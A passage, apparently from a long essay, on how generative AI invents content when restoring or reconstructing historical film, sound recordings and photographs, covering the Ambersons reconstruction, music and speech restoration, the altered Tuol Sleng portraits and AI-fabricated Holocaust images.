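The researchers' software marked in advance what a model would have to invent, and a slider let the participants choose any camera move between the one they had filmed and the one they wanted. None of the seven would let the model generate the performer. One said that there should be "nothing to be hallucinated on the face", and another objected to false emotions and dialogue. They stopped the slider where they felt the face or the actor's identity began to suffer.

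They readily let the model fill plain, textureless background walls, but different participants also wanted to protect important props, dressed sets, key moments of the story and text on screen. One said that the amount of invented material mattered less than the quality of the regions that needed it. Similarly, an emblem in a bodhisattva's crown takes up very little of the painting but identifies the figure.

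Tran and colleagues recruited only seven people, through professional networks, and the participants used the software for about an hour. They could also often choose to film more, whereas the cast of *Ambersons* cannot be filmed again. Filmmakers might accept more invention when refusing to generate a face means doing without the shot. Still, in the part of the study where nobody could film again, the participants chose a less ambitious camera move to keep the face intact.

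Their comfort with these models rose during the study, from a median of 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale. They attributed this to seeing what the model would invent and being able to prevent it. They therefore objected only to particular uses of the technology. Tran and colleagues suggest the same selective approach for cultural heritage, and warn that more realistic output makes inventions harder to detect.

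For *Ambersons*, these preferences would allow a camera to move through rooms that Fable had rebuilt from photographs, as long as Fable did not treat the Ambersons' furnished mansion as a blank wall. The actors would appear only as photographs or drawings, with the script read aloud. Fable's plan goes much further, because its main attraction is the chance to watch the lost performances.

### The estate, the rights and the plan for 2027

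Welles's estate learned of the project from the press. According to JoBlo, its spokesperson told *Variety* that the announcement was a disappointing attempt to gain publicity from Welles's genius and that the result would be a "purely mechanical exercise". The estate had already approved an AI model of Welles's voice for advertising, so it was not opposed to AI in general. It objected that Fable had not told it in advance, and that a program lacks the creative instinct that made the film worth rebuilding.

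Fable also had no rights to the film. Saatchi acknowledged that Warner Bros. and RKO hold them, and said the aim was academic, with showings in universities and archives from about 2027. Den of Geek's *Controversial “Holy Grail” Project to Restore Classic Movie Using AI* reports that Saatchi has since been trying to persuade the estate and Warner Bros. to let the project go further. Welles's daughter Beatrice remains sceptical but now says the team has "enormous respect" for her father and the film.

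Open Culture's *The Lost Scenes of Orson Welles’ The Magnificent Ambersons* (May 2026) described the work as under way and reported a comparison with Ted Turner, the television owner who had more than 100 black-and-white films colourised for broadcast in the 1980s. Welles's *Citizen Kane* was not colourised only because his contract specified a black-and-white picture. Both projects put something on screen that the director did not make, and neither destroys any surviving film. But viewers who distrusted Turner's colours could watch the black-and-white originals, which is not possible for the lost *Ambersons* scenes.

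The reconstruction was still unfinished in August 2026, when La Provincia di Como reported in *L'AI riporta in vita i classici del cinema* (2026) that the 43 minutes "will be" rebuilt. Once the reconstruction is ready, the choice of audience will matter a good deal. People at an archive screening would know which scenes were new and could have the script and photographs beside them. In a general release, the new scenes would run straight into the surviving ones, with the same faces and black-and-white look, and clips of them could circulate without explanation.

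## Restoring old sound recordings

The lost *Ambersons* scenes need performances that no surviving film contains. Most old sound recordings have a milder problem. The performance is there, but noise covers it, other sounds mix with it, or the equipment captured only part of it. Engineers have three different ways of dealing with this:

- Denoising removes sounds the performers did not make, such as the clicks and hiss of a gramophone disc.
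- Source separation splits a recording into tracks, such as a voice and a piano.
- Bandwidth extension generates frequencies that the equipment never captured.

A denoiser can remove quiet music along with the hiss, but it normally adds nothing, and separation normally only sorts the sounds already on the tape. Bandwidth extension has to invent sound. This distinction is becoming less clear because generative models can now also denoise and separate recordings, and they may add sound in the process.

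### Lennon's voice on a cassette

The Beatles' "Now and Then", released in November 2023, is an example of separation. John Lennon recorded the demo at home in New York in the late 1970s. Giles Martin, who co-produced the finished song, describes the demo in an interview on Michigan Public (2023) as Lennon at the piano with a television on in the background.

The film director Peter Jackson's team already had a suitable program, MAL. The team had developed it for a documentary made from 1969 footage, most of which had sound from a single microphone, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Paul McCartney sent the team the cassette and got back three tracks, which The Paul McCartney Project lists as the voice, the piano and everything else in the room.

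Separation programs have commonly worked by masking, which divides the recording into small cells, each covering a brief moment and a narrow range of frequencies, and estimates how much of each cell belongs to each source. Suppose one cell has a strength of 10 and the program assigns 70% of it to the voice, so the voice track gets 7 and the piano track gets 3. If the true shares were equal, both tracks are wrong, but all the sound in them still came from the cassette, and masking cannot add sound where the tape has none.

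Martin says in MusicTech's *It might have been easier if I used AI, but I didn’t* that the software only extracted Lennon's voice, and that he made the backing vocals without AI. The press coverage was less clear. DW's June 2023 headline, *'New' Beatles track created with the help of AI*, was accurate but did not explain what the AI had done. Some fans assumed that a program had imitated Lennon's voice, as in the AI cover songs then circulating online. McCartney replied, as MusicRadar reports, that "nothing has been artificially or synthetically created". Even so, Popular Science's *Listen to ‘Now and Then’ by The Beatles* says that the AI "ostensibly" covered weak passages with synthesized approximations of the voice, which contradicts Martin's account.

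The worry about Lennon's voice also drew attention away from the parts of the song that really were new. Fortune (2023) lists McCartney's bass, Ringo Starr's drums, a string arrangement and a slide guitar solo in the style of George Harrison, who died in 2001. The song does include guitar parts from Harrison's 1995 sessions, so even without AI, a listener could easily mistake the solo for his playing.

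MAL is proprietary, so outsiders have to rely on what its users report. One possible check is mixture consistency, which *Iterative Audio Separation with Mixture Consistency via MIMO Model Extension* (2026) describes as a requirement that the separated tracks add up to the original recording, and calls essential for music restoration. If the tracks don't add up, the program has lost or added something. But passing the test doesn't prove that the voice track is genuine, because an opposite error in another track can cancel out an invented sound in the voice track.

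The check matters more now than it did in 2023. Some newer separators synthesize the waveform of the sound the user wants instead of masking the recording (*FlowSep 2*, 2026). The paper on one such system, *SURF* (2026), warns of hallucination and says that it may make the provenance of processed recordings harder to trace. The label "AI isolated the voice" is therefore less reassuring than it used to be.

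### Frequencies the disc never captured

A musical note consists of a main frequency, the fundamental, and a series of higher overtones that give an instrument or voice its colour. Early gramophone equipment lost most of the sound above 3 or 4 kHz, so the notes survive but sound dull. Eloi Moliner and Vesa Välimäki of Aalto University in Finland have worked on putting the overtones back. In *BEHM-GAN* (2022), they reported what they believed was the first successful extension of the frequency range of real historical music recordings. *Blind Audio Bandwidth Extension* (Moliner, Elvander and Välimäki, 2023) introduced a diffusion method called BABE.

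BABE needs a degradation model, which describes what the old equipment did to the sound. It uses a simple filter that leaves sound below a certain frequency unchanged and cuts higher frequencies more and more steeply, with five points where the slope changes. Nobody knows the correct settings for a particular disc, so the program must estimate them while it restores the music. This makes the restoration a blind inverse problem, in which both the damage and the original sound are unknown.

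Moliner and colleagues trained the prior, a diffusion model, on about 200 hours of solo piano played by virtuosos. They used no damaged recordings, so the model learned only what good piano recordings sound like.

The program first removes the disc's surface noise. It then adds enough random noise to swamp the missing high frequencies but not the surviving low ones, and removes this noise in 35 steps. At each step it passes its current guess through the filter and compares the result with the old recording. Some image models do much the same with known damage, but this program adjusts the filter as well as the music. Restoring eight seconds of piano takes about a minute on a powerful graphics processor.

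The comparison keeps the model from changing the notes. When Moliner and colleagues switched it off, the model added piano tones that did not belong in the music. But the comparison has little effect on the frequencies that the disc lost. Suppose the filter starts to cut at 3 kHz and reduces the sound tenfold with each octave. At 12 kHz, two octaves higher, it lets through a hundredth of the strength. If the model doubles the strength of an overtone there from 1 to 2, the filtered version changes only from 0.01 to 0.02, a change that noise on an old disc would easily hide.

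The unknown filter creates another ambiguity, because a mellow piano recorded on good equipment and a bright piano recorded on poor equipment could leave the same groove in the disc. A model trained on bright modern recordings will tend to attribute the muted sound to the equipment rather than the piano.

*A Diffusion-Based Generative Equalizer for Music Restoration* (Moliner, Turunen and colleagues, 2024) extends the group's method to singers with a new version, BABE-2. Its filter can rise as well as fall, because the recording horn strengthened some frequencies and weakened others. BABE-2 can also generate missing bass.

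Newer work handles orchestral recordings. In *End-to-End Historical Music Restoration in Latent Space*, Cho, Koo and colleagues (2026) made training pairs by damaging about seven hours of modern classical recordings. Their program changes the tone with a filter, distorts the loud passages, filters the sound again, cuts off the highest and lowest frequencies and adds gramophone noise. It varies the settings at random so that the network trains on many kinds of damage.

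Their network takes the old recording as input and generates a clean version in ten steps. BABE filters its output and compares it with the disc, but this network does not. It follows the recording only as closely as it learned to in training, so it could also change the surviving notes.

### What the listening tests measured

| Test | Listeners counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s piano discs, quality from 0 to 100 | 12 | BABE had a median of 64 ("Good"), while listeners mostly rated the denoised discs "Poor" |
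| Old discs of other instruments, BABE or denoising only | 11 | Almost all preferred BABE for strings and woodwind, but opinion was divided on brass |
| Orchestral discs of 1911–1925, quality from 1 to 5 | 22 | Cho and colleagues' network 3.89, BABE-2 3.52, untouched discs 1.17 |
| The same discs, preservation from 1 to 5 | 22 | Cho and colleagues' network 4.32, BABE-2 3.70 |

Listeners clearly prefer the extended versions. Brass gained less, probably because brass instruments produce less sound in the missing range.

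None of these tests could measure whether the new overtones were right, because nobody has the original sound. In the piano test, the reference was a modern recording of the same piece by a different pianist on a different piano. It gave listeners an example of good sound quality, but not of how the 1920s pianist had sounded.

The preservation test is more relevant to the question. Cho and colleagues asked people how well each version kept the melody, instruments and style of the old disc. But the excerpts lasted only five seconds, and listeners could compare them only with what the disc contained, so they could notice a wrong note but not a wrong overtone at 10 kHz.

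Screening the listeners also affected the score of 1.17 for the untouched discs. Cho and colleagues excluded 16 of their 38 participants, keeping only people whose average rating was at least 4 for clean recordings and less than 2 for unprocessed ones, so anyone who liked the sound of old discs was excluded. The comparison between the two restoration methods is more reliable, though the orchestral music put BABE-2 at a disadvantage because it was developed for solo piano and voice.

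In an earlier test, Moliner and colleagues could compare the restorations with the originals, because they had cut the high frequencies from modern piano recordings themselves. Some participants said afterwards that certain restored excerpts sounded better than the real recordings. The researchers think the model left out the small noises and impurities of the originals because it could not reproduce them, which made the excerpts sound better but less accurate.

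### What a historian of performance could conclude

Digital audio with 44,100 samples a second can hold frequencies up to 22.05 kHz. If the transfer of a disc stops at 5 kHz and the restored version fills the whole range, the model has generated

(22.05 − 5) ÷ 22.05 = 0.77

or about 77% of the frequency range. The discs of the tenor Enrico Caruso and the soprano Nellie Melba that Moliner and colleagues discuss in detail stop at about 4 kHz, which raises the figure to 82%.

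The figure exaggerates how much of what we hear is invented, because the ear hears pitch in octaves. The surviving range, from 20 Hz to 5 kHz, covers about eight octaves, and the generated part adds only about two. The highest note on a piano has a fundamental just below 4.2 kHz, so the fundamental of every note the pianist played survives. The generated part contains overtones, the hiss of consonants, and the sharp start of a struck or bowed note.

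A historian could therefore use the restored version to study the notes, the tempo and most of the rhythm of such a performance, but the untouched transfer contains all of these too. Everything new in the restored version came from the training recordings, so it adds no evidence about the performance. The restored version may help a tired listener notice something, which the historian can then check in the transfer.

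Restoration can alter even the frequencies that survive on the disc. Moliner and colleagues found that BABE-2 sometimes cuts short subtle portamentos, the slides that singers make between notes. The program compares its output with the disc, but errors in soft singing barely affect that comparison. Someone counting Caruso's slides on restored discs would probably find too few. The earlier piano model also failed most often in very soft passages, until the researchers changed its settings.

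The timbre is much less reliable. To restore a singer, Moliner and colleagues first trained the model on many modern voices and then on about half an hour of one living singer who sounded similar. They chose each living singer by reading contemporary descriptions of the historical voice and listening to the discs, which they admit took some imagination. Caruso's missing overtones therefore come partly from a singer labelled "Male-2" in a modern collection, and those of the tenor Beniamino Gigli partly from "Male-11", so a historian comparing the two restorations would partly be comparing the modern singers.

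The restored Caruso is recognisable and sounds warmer and fuller. Melba's voice sounds slightly breathy and lacks its ring, probably because a 4 kHz limit removes more of a high voice's overtones. Moliner and colleagues report these faults. They evaluated the singers' restored recordings with automatic scores and by listening themselves, but did not run a listening test.

No one could study diction from these versions either. The hiss of an *s* or *f* lies mostly above the disc's frequency limit, so the model has to generate it. BABE-2 works without the words of the aria and puts consonants where they are statistically likely. In one excerpt from Caruso's "Vesti la giubba", it put a consonant in the wrong place.

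BABE-2 may correct some of the horn's colouring in the surviving frequency range, but only if its estimate of the filter is right, and nobody has an undamaged Caruso recording to check it against. The researchers are therefore too generous when they conclude that the program gives scholars a more accurate picture of particular features of a recording or interpretation.

Recent work shows how much freedom a model has in choosing overtones. *Single-step Controllable Music Bandwidth Extension With Flow Matching* (2026) lets users steer the generated sound. *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution* (2025) generates many versions from the same input and measures how much they vary. Publishing several versions would show historians where the recording doesn't determine the sound, although all the versions could share the same error, as repeated fills of a mural can.

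*MSRBench* (2025), a paper on testing music restoration, argues that when information is lost, tests should measure whether the output serves its purpose rather than whether it precisely matches the original. This is sensible for someone who wants to enjoy an old song. But a historian wants to know what the original sounded like, so in that case the two tests are the same.

### When enhancement changes the words

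In speech, an invented detail can change what a person said. In *PASE*, Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied programs that clean up speech, and distinguished linguistic hallucinations, which change the words, from acoustic ones, which change the speaker's voice. They added noise, sometimes stronger than the voice, to 1,000 recordings of people reading English books aloud. They then cleaned the recordings with several programs and ran the results through a speech recogniser.

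| Version | Word error rate | Similarity to the speaker's voice | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 2.60% | 1.00 | 3.26 |
| Noisy recording | 14.35% | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| TF-GridNet (not generative) | 9.93% | 0.80 | 2.62 |
| StoRM (diffusion) | 45.94% | 0.63 | 2.55 |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 | 21.32% | 0.60 | 4.09 |
| PASE | 7.49% | 0.80 | 3.09 |

The last column comes from a program that predicts how people would rate the sound. It rated Adobe's output above the clean original, though the recogniser got more words wrong in that output than in the untreated noisy audio. The error rates include the recogniser's own mistakes, so they don't show exactly how many words a human listener would hear differently. But Rong and colleagues used a separate program to measure voice similarity, and its fall also suggests that the processing altered the speech.

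Enhancement is not always harmful. TF-GridNet, which isn't generative, made the speech easier to recognise and preserved the speaker's voice. So did PASE, which is generative but relies on a speech model that has learned which sequences of speech sounds are likely. PASE still fills in some of its output from those learned patterns, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee that any particular word is correct.

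A 2025 speech enhancement contest showed how easily people miss such errors. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that listeners gave their highest rating, 3.69 out of 5, to a purely generative system. Speech recognition software got 67.9% of the characters right in that system's output, compared with 73.4% in the untouched noisy recordings. The overall winner, which was not generative, reached 79.8% but was rated only 3.24. Listeners heard each clip without the original and rated only its overall quality, so they had no reason to penalise a wrong word.

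The generative system did far worse in some other languages. For Japanese, which was not in its training data, accuracy fell from 74.5% in the noisy recordings to 36.8% in the system's output. Where the noise was strong, the output sometimes resembled English or another European language. For Chinese, accuracy fell even further, from 69.3% to 20.1%, even though Chinese was in the training data. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025), a later paper on the listening tests, recommends using native listeners and checking the speech sounds separately. These results are a particular warning for archives with interviews in languages that have few recordings to train on.

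Enhancement can also make voices harder to identify. In *French Listening Tests for the Assessment of Intelligibility, Quality, and Identity* (2025), people identified speakers correctly 82% of the time from throat microphone recordings, and four percentage points less often after enhancement. Enhancement had no noticeable effect on identification with two better sensors.

All these experiments used modern speech, mostly with artificial noise, so their error rates don't apply directly to a 1950s interview on worn tape. But the errors are worst in the poorest recordings, where archives would most want help. Suppose a witness says "I did not see him there" and a passing lorry covers the "not". A careful transcriber would write "inaudible", much as an editor of papyri prints dots. A generative program may produce a smooth sentence without the "not", leaving a court or a historian with a fabricated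 statement in the witness's own voice and nothing in the new file to show that a word is missing.

*AuraSE* (Shen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a transcript along with the noisy recording to help it reinforce speech that is hard to make out. The system came first on 11 of 12 measures in tests with artificial noise. But the transcript comes from a speech recogniser that worked on the same noisy recording. If the recogniser got a name wrong, the model may pronounce the wrong name clearly, and anyone who checked the transcript against the enhanced recording would seem to find it confirmed. Textual restorations in square brackets have misled historians in a similar way.

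### The untouched transfer

*The Safeguarding of the Audiovisual Heritage* (2017), a statement of principles from the International Association of Sound and Audiovisual Archives (IASA) known as TC 03, requires that digitising a recording not compromise its content. Under IASA's *Technical Processing and Preservation*, which refers to TC 03, archives should make transfers without subjective changes to the sound. They may apply denoising or other enhancement only to a copy of the unmodified transfer, such as the copy they give to listeners.

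The rule explicitly covers denoising, and it clearly applies to generated overtones too. It lets an archive try any new method without risk, since a better program can start again from the transfer. It also lets a scholar check a doubtful consonant or a missing "not" against the transfer. The researchers who restore music can make the same kind of check, because they took their test discs from digitised copies on the Internet Archive, where anyone can listen.

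But the rule protects the recording rather than the listener. Most people will hear Caruso through a streaming service or a video clip and will not look for the transfer in an archive's catalogue. They can't tell from a label such as "restored" whether an engineer removed some hiss or a model generated four fifths of the frequency range. Viewers can sometimes find the edge of a repair by looking closely at a painting, but listeners have no equivalent way to check a finished mix. They also tend to prefer the generated version, so they have little reason to suspect it.

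Adding restored recordings to the training data could also mislead later models, as restored names can. A model could learn that the "Male-2" overtones are part of Caruso's voice.

An archive could reduce the problem by letting listeners switch between the two versions to hear how much the restoration changed. For music, it could also keep the generated high frequencies on a separate track that listeners can turn down. This would not work for a spoken interview in which the program had altered the words. In that case, the safest public copy is the unrestored transfer, perhaps lightly denoised, with a transcript that marks the inaudible places.

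## Altered and invented historical photographs

An archive that keeps the untouched transfer of a recording lets anyone check what a restorer changed. Museums can make the same check possible by publishing scans of their photographs. In April 2021, internet users relied on such scans to discover within a day that someone had added smiles to photographs of murdered prisoners. Many of the fake historical photographs that have spread on social media since 2025 are harder to expose because a program generated the whole picture, so there is no original to compare it with.

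### Smiles at Tuol Sleng

The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, turned Tuol Sleng, a school in Phnom Penh, into a prison known as S-21. Guards there photographed the prisoners, estimated at 14,000 to 20,000 people, and later killed nearly all of them. The Tuol Sleng Genocide Museum now displays the portraits on its walls and online.

On 9 April 2021, Vice published an interview with Matt Loughrey, an Irish artist who colourises old photographs, together with his versions of some of the portraits. According to the BBC's *Cambodia criticises edited photos of Khmer Rouge victims*, he said he wanted to humanise the victims. The Independent's *Cambodia condemns photo artist who ‘added smiles’ to images* notes that the article did not include the originals. VOD, a Cambodian news outlet, reports that people were sharing the museum's unsmiling originals a day later.

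Jordan Lloyd, a professional photo colouriser, laid Loughrey's versions over the museum's scans. In *Some photographs should be left alone from manipulation*, Lloyd (2021) lists six portraits by inventory number. Four had gained a smile, one of which showed the young woman's teeth. The other two had only new colour and sharper detail in the face and clothing. In one of the smiling portraits, a cable had disappeared and a smudge on the wall had become what looked like a bloody handprint. A trace of the museum's watermark remained in a corner.

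It isn't certain that AI made the smiles. Lloyd thought the added detail looked like AI enhancement, and got a similar result by running a 1941 portrait of an unsmiling American through phone apps. But Lloyd acknowledged that Loughrey may have worked differently.

In the interview, Loughrey said that in 100 images he had looked at, the women tended to smile more than the men, and he suggested that they were nervous or trying to befriend their captors. VOD checked the archive and found that none of the women who smiled in his versions smiled in the originals, and that only one man had a slight smirk. Loughrey had based a theory about how prisoners behaved on false smiles, much as Hammond had used his own restoration of the Philippi inscription to support a theory about Macedonian kings.

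The man with the smirk is an example of a genuine face with a false caption. Loughrey identified him as a farmer named Bora and said that his son had been in touch. A woman recognised him as her uncle, Khva Leang, a primary school teacher whose only children had also died. She wrote that for a moment she had imagined having a living cousin. Lloyd adds that the magazine Southeast Asia Globe later confirmed the family's account.

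### How Cambodians responded

Cambodia's culture ministry demanded on 11 April that Vice and Loughrey remove the pictures. It said they harmed the victims' dignity and the reality of Cambodian history, and violated the museum's rights as owner of the photographs. The Art Newspaper (2021) reports that the ministry also thought Loughrey might have broken the country's 2005 Archives Act. Loughrey had said he was talking to the museum, but the ministry replied that it had never had contact with him.

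Vice took the article down that day, saying the piece had not met its editorial standards. Norng Chan Phal, who survived S-21 as a child, feared that such pictures would make it seem that "we were fine" in the prison. The National Cambodian Heritage Museum and Killing Fields Memorial in Chicago organised a petition, arguing that survivors and their families were the stewards of this history and objecting, as others did, that nobody had asked the families.

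People disagreed about whether colour alone would have been acceptable. Lloyd defends colourisation that is based on historical research and shown with the original, though not for these portraits. Youk Chhang, who directs the Documentation Center of Cambodia, told VOD that the archive bans any edits. A colour chosen without evidence is a guess, but viewers can compare it with the black-and-white original if the two are shown together. Adding a smile is worse, because it changes what the photograph records about a person facing torture. "Years later, the forger asks him to smile," wrote the Cambodian film-maker Rithy Panh, in a line quoted in the University of Washington's *SEAC-AES Statement about manipulated S-21 images* (2021).

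### Invented victims of the Holocaust

In May 2025, journalists at the Israeli news site Newsru.co.il noticed Facebook posts with short biographies of Holocaust victims and suspiciously perfect portraits of children. EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025), an investigation by the fact-checking outlet Provereno, found that the portraits were AI-generated. The names often came from the database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, but the dates, places and personal details were mostly invented. Several posts, each with a different face, described a Bluma Kestenberg born in Kraków in 1928. The database lists two women of that name, born elsewhere in 1889 and 1909.

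Other posts paired true information with fake portraits. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025) reports the Auschwitz Memorial's complaint that a page called "90's History" was copying names, dates and biographical facts from its posts and adding generated images. Provereno also found genuine photographs of victims that someone had altered with AI.

The motive was mostly money. Facebook pays some page owners according to the reactions their posts get, and Provereno cites an estimate of $0.0065 for each like, comment or share. One post on "90's History" had about 9,600 likes, 1,270 comments and 970 shares, so it could have earned

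11,840 × $0.0065 ≈ $77

Provereno could not confirm that the page was in the payment scheme. But the pages posted 10 to 50 times a day at almost no cost, and many had taken over accounts that already had an audience. "90's History" had been the official page of the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office.

The BBC traced many such images to content creators in Pakistan who work closely together. One, who said he made no Holocaust images himself, estimated that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if it appealed to viewers in rich countries. When the BBC first asked him about the Holocaust, he did not know what the word meant. Provereno also found pages run from India, Myanmar and Nigeria, and concluded that the pages in its sample were run independently and copied each other's successful posts.

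Some fakes have a political purpose. In CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026), Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation for the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, says fake images of well-fed prisoners are meant to suggest that the camps were not so bad.

Even sympathetic images can give a false impression when there are enough of them. *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (Possin, 2026) analysed 100 AI-generated Facebook posts about concentration camps from June to August 2026, half images and half videos. Of these, 33 showed prisoners comforting or helping one another, 28 showed grateful prisoners with their liberators, and only 11 showed people who were dead or badly injured. Prisoners did help one another, so many of these scenes could have happened, but together they present the camps as a story of hope.

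### Disproving a picture that has no original

An altered photograph still contains part of a real record, and anyone who finds the original can see what changed. People have to disprove an invented photograph some other way, because it has no original.

| Picture | Genuine | Altered or invented | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Tuol Sleng portraits | The person and the pose | Smile and colours | The museum's scans |
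| The portrait of "Bora" | The person and the expression | Colours, name and life story | His niece recognised him |
| A "childhood photo" of Peter Kraus | His name and the fact that he survived | The face and most of the story | Kraus denied it |
| A violinist at Auschwitz | The camp | The musician and the scene | The violin had three strings |

Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland, escaped deportation to Auschwitz as a child. Summers (2026), in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, reports that Kraus rejected almost every detail of the biography in a post about him, which wrongly placed him in Auschwitz. He also rejected the face, which lacked the glasses he wore at eight. Similar posts purported to show Olga Horak, who survived five camps and died in 2024, and her grandson had to say that the girl in the picture was not her. As survivors die, fewer people will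 be able to recognise a false face.

Technical mistakes help expose AI-generated images only until image models improve. According to EBU Spotlight's *Auschwitz Memorial steps in over viral AI photo of violinist*, fact-checkers noticed that the violin was missing a string and ran the image through two AI detectors, which rated it very likely to be AI-generated.

Invented photographs also cast doubt on genuine ones, especially at Auschwitz, where only a handful of photographs taken inside the camp during the war survive. Pawel Sawicki, a spokesman for the Auschwitz Memorial, warned in NDTV's *Auschwitz Museum Warns Against Fake AI Images Of Victims* that if people see invented victims, someone could claim that "the whole thing is made up". He later told the BBC that commenters were already calling pictures on the Memorial's own page AI-generated. In a January 2026 statement, which the British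 MP Chi Onwurah (2026) reposted, the Memorial described photography as an implicit contract in which viewers trust that "a photographer stood in a real place, at a real moment".

### What the platforms did

The Memorial reported "90's History" and a second page to Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta replied that the content did not violate its policies and would stay up, according to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*. When the BBC later asked about several accounts, Meta removed some of them, including ones the Memorial had flagged. But Meta told the BBC that the fake images themselves did not break its rules, and that it had removed the accounts for impersonating others or trading pages.

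German memorials and archives appealed to social media platforms in a January 2026 open letter, Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms*. They asked the platforms to look for AI-generated Holocaust distortions themselves, let users report them as misinformation, stop paying accounts that post them, label all AI images and consult the memorials on detection. Two weeks later, the historian Iris Groschek said no American company had answered. TikTok had replied that it wanted to stop payments to the accounts and introduce automated checks.

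Possin's count shows how patchy Facebook's labels still were in the summer of 2026.

| AI notice | 50 images | 50 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Label from the platform | 26 | 8 |
| Visible watermark | 1 | 13 |
| No notice at all, even from users in the most relevant comments | 17 | 24 |

Possin acknowledges that these are not estimates for Facebook as a whole. The sample began with searches for one camp, Neuengamme, and Possin limited the number of posts from the most active accounts. Most of the posts also reached few people. The median was 115 likes and the highest 2,307, and some of the likes may have come from automated accounts. Earlier posts, such as the one with 9,600 likes, did much better, but Possin sees the main problem as the number of posts rather than the reach of any one of them. In August the Auschwitz Memorial was still asking platforms to restrict images that "replace authentic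 historical evidence with fiction".

### Remembering an edited picture

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such pictures change what people remember, using 200 adults in the United States. One of the researchers, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, is known for showing that suggestion can implant false memories.

The participants looked at 24 photographs for two minutes and played Pac-Man for another two. Four groups of 50 then each saw a different second set. Finally, the participants answered a question about each original photograph, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers had used AI to edit 12 of the 24 photographs, and counted each wrong answer about those 12 as a false memory.

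| Second set | Average false memories out of 12 | Average confidence in them |
|---|---|---|
| The original images again | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| AI videos made from the originals | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited images | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| AI videos made from the edited images | 4.6 | 5.4 |

The edited videos doubled the number of false memories, adding about 2.4 wrong answers out of 12. People who saw the originals twice also made mistakes, so some of the errors in every group were ordinary forgetting or guessing. Edited images clearly produced more false memories than the originals, but the researchers do not report the further rise from edited images to edited videos as statistically significant. Confidence rose significantly only for the edited videos.

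Edits to people misled participants most often. In the edited-video group, 45% of the answers about them were wrong, compared with 19% in the group that saw the originals twice. This category included changes of expression, as in the Tuol Sleng photographs, and changes of gender and ethnicity.

Every participant saw the second set of images labeled as enhanced, and the instructions described them as filtered versions, but the edits still misled people. The experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show whether labels reduced the effect. The labels also didn't identify which details had changed, and a viewer who knew that a smile had been added might have been less easily misled.

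The result applies only loosely to historical memory. The participants were remembering pictures they had seen a few minutes earlier. Most people who saw the smiling prisoners in Vice had probably never seen the originals, so they had no earlier memory to distort, and the altered picture was their first information about the prison. They might believe it more easily than someone who had seen the real portrait, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not test whether the false memories lasted or whether a correction could remove them. The edits misled people about archival and documentary pictures too, though the test included only four of these.

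Family photographs may be a closer comparison. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants saw a fake photograph of a childhood event that never happened and did imagination exercises over three interviews. Half of them came to remember the event, fully or partly. A grandchild looking at an invented portrait of Olga Horak has no interviewer to encourage a false memory, but may see the picture many times.

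### How a picture outlasts its correction

Vice withdrew the Tuol Sleng article within two days, but the pictures remained available. Lloyd removed them from his essay, as the museum and the government wished, but linked to a saved copy of the article and to a thread that showed some of them. He had good reason to include the links, since readers could not otherwise judge what had happened, but they also helped to preserve the pictures, as criticism of a fake often does.

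Copying an image can also remove the information that explains it. Lloyd writes that when people repost colourised photographs, the colouriser's notes and the original photographer's name often disappear. Facebook's labels are equally easy to lose because they appear beside the post and aren't part of the picture. In Possin's sample, Facebook had labelled 26 images, but only one image carried an AI company's watermark that would remain in a saved copy. Machine-readable credentials inside a file are meant to help with this. Once the explanation is gone, people can attach a new story to the same picture. Provereno found pages that reused one image with different captions, and the violinist's story circulated in several languages.

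Recommendation systems help spread the copies. According to Provereno, a user who likes a post from Yad Vashem will soon see more posts about Holocaust victims, most probably from other pages. Makhortykh (2026) writes in *The Mnemonic Paradox* that there has never been more high-quality information about the Holocaust, and that the difficulty is getting it to audiences.

The copies plausibly also appear in search results and in the data used to train image models, though the evidence is much weaker. The BBC and Provereno traced the pages and the money but did not measure how high the fakes rank in searches for a victim's name or how many end up in training data.

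In SAPIENS's *The Hopes and Hazards for AI in Reconstructing Ancient Worlds*, Colleen Morgan, a digital archaeologist at the University of York, calls archaeological reconstructions "sticky" because new findings do not easily displace them. She argues that generative AI makes this worse because outdated pictures become part of its training data.

Two studies give figures for the first half of this argument. Stephanie Moser examined 550 reconstructions of human evolution and found that only men hunted, made tools and art, or performed rituals. Diane Gifford-Gonzalez found 231 pictures of prehistoric men, none of whom was touching a child, a woman or an older person. Those pictures do not match what archaeologists know about the variety of past societies. Morgan gives no figures for the second half, the effect on AI models. Researchers could test it by generating several hundred scenes of prehistoric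 life with current models and counting the same features. If the men never touched a child, that would suggest the old pictures had shaped the models, although modern stereotypes in other training pictures could produce the same result.

Possin's sample contains a hint of this process. Barbed wire or fences appeared in 69 of the 100 posts and deep mud in 45, but none showed strong sunshine. Possin suggests the mud may come from the training material, or from page owners who wanted more drama. If developers train on these posts, their models could learn an even narrower picture of the camps, as happens when restored names go back into a database of inscriptions.

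Morgan wants archaeologists to keep making pictures, since drawing a site helps them understand it, but she wants viewers to know which parts rest on data. Another archaeologist, Simon James, has noted that illustrators can avoid guessing by placing a cloud of smoke over the part nobody knows. A generated scene usually has detail everywhere, and Morgan says viewers cannot separate the researched parts from the hallucinated ones.

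### Enhanced video in a murder trial

Courts can refuse a doubtful image before anyone relies on it, as a judge in King County, Washington, did in *State v. Puloka* on 29 March 2024. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 bar shooting. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he argued that he had fired in self-defence and killed the victims unintentionally.

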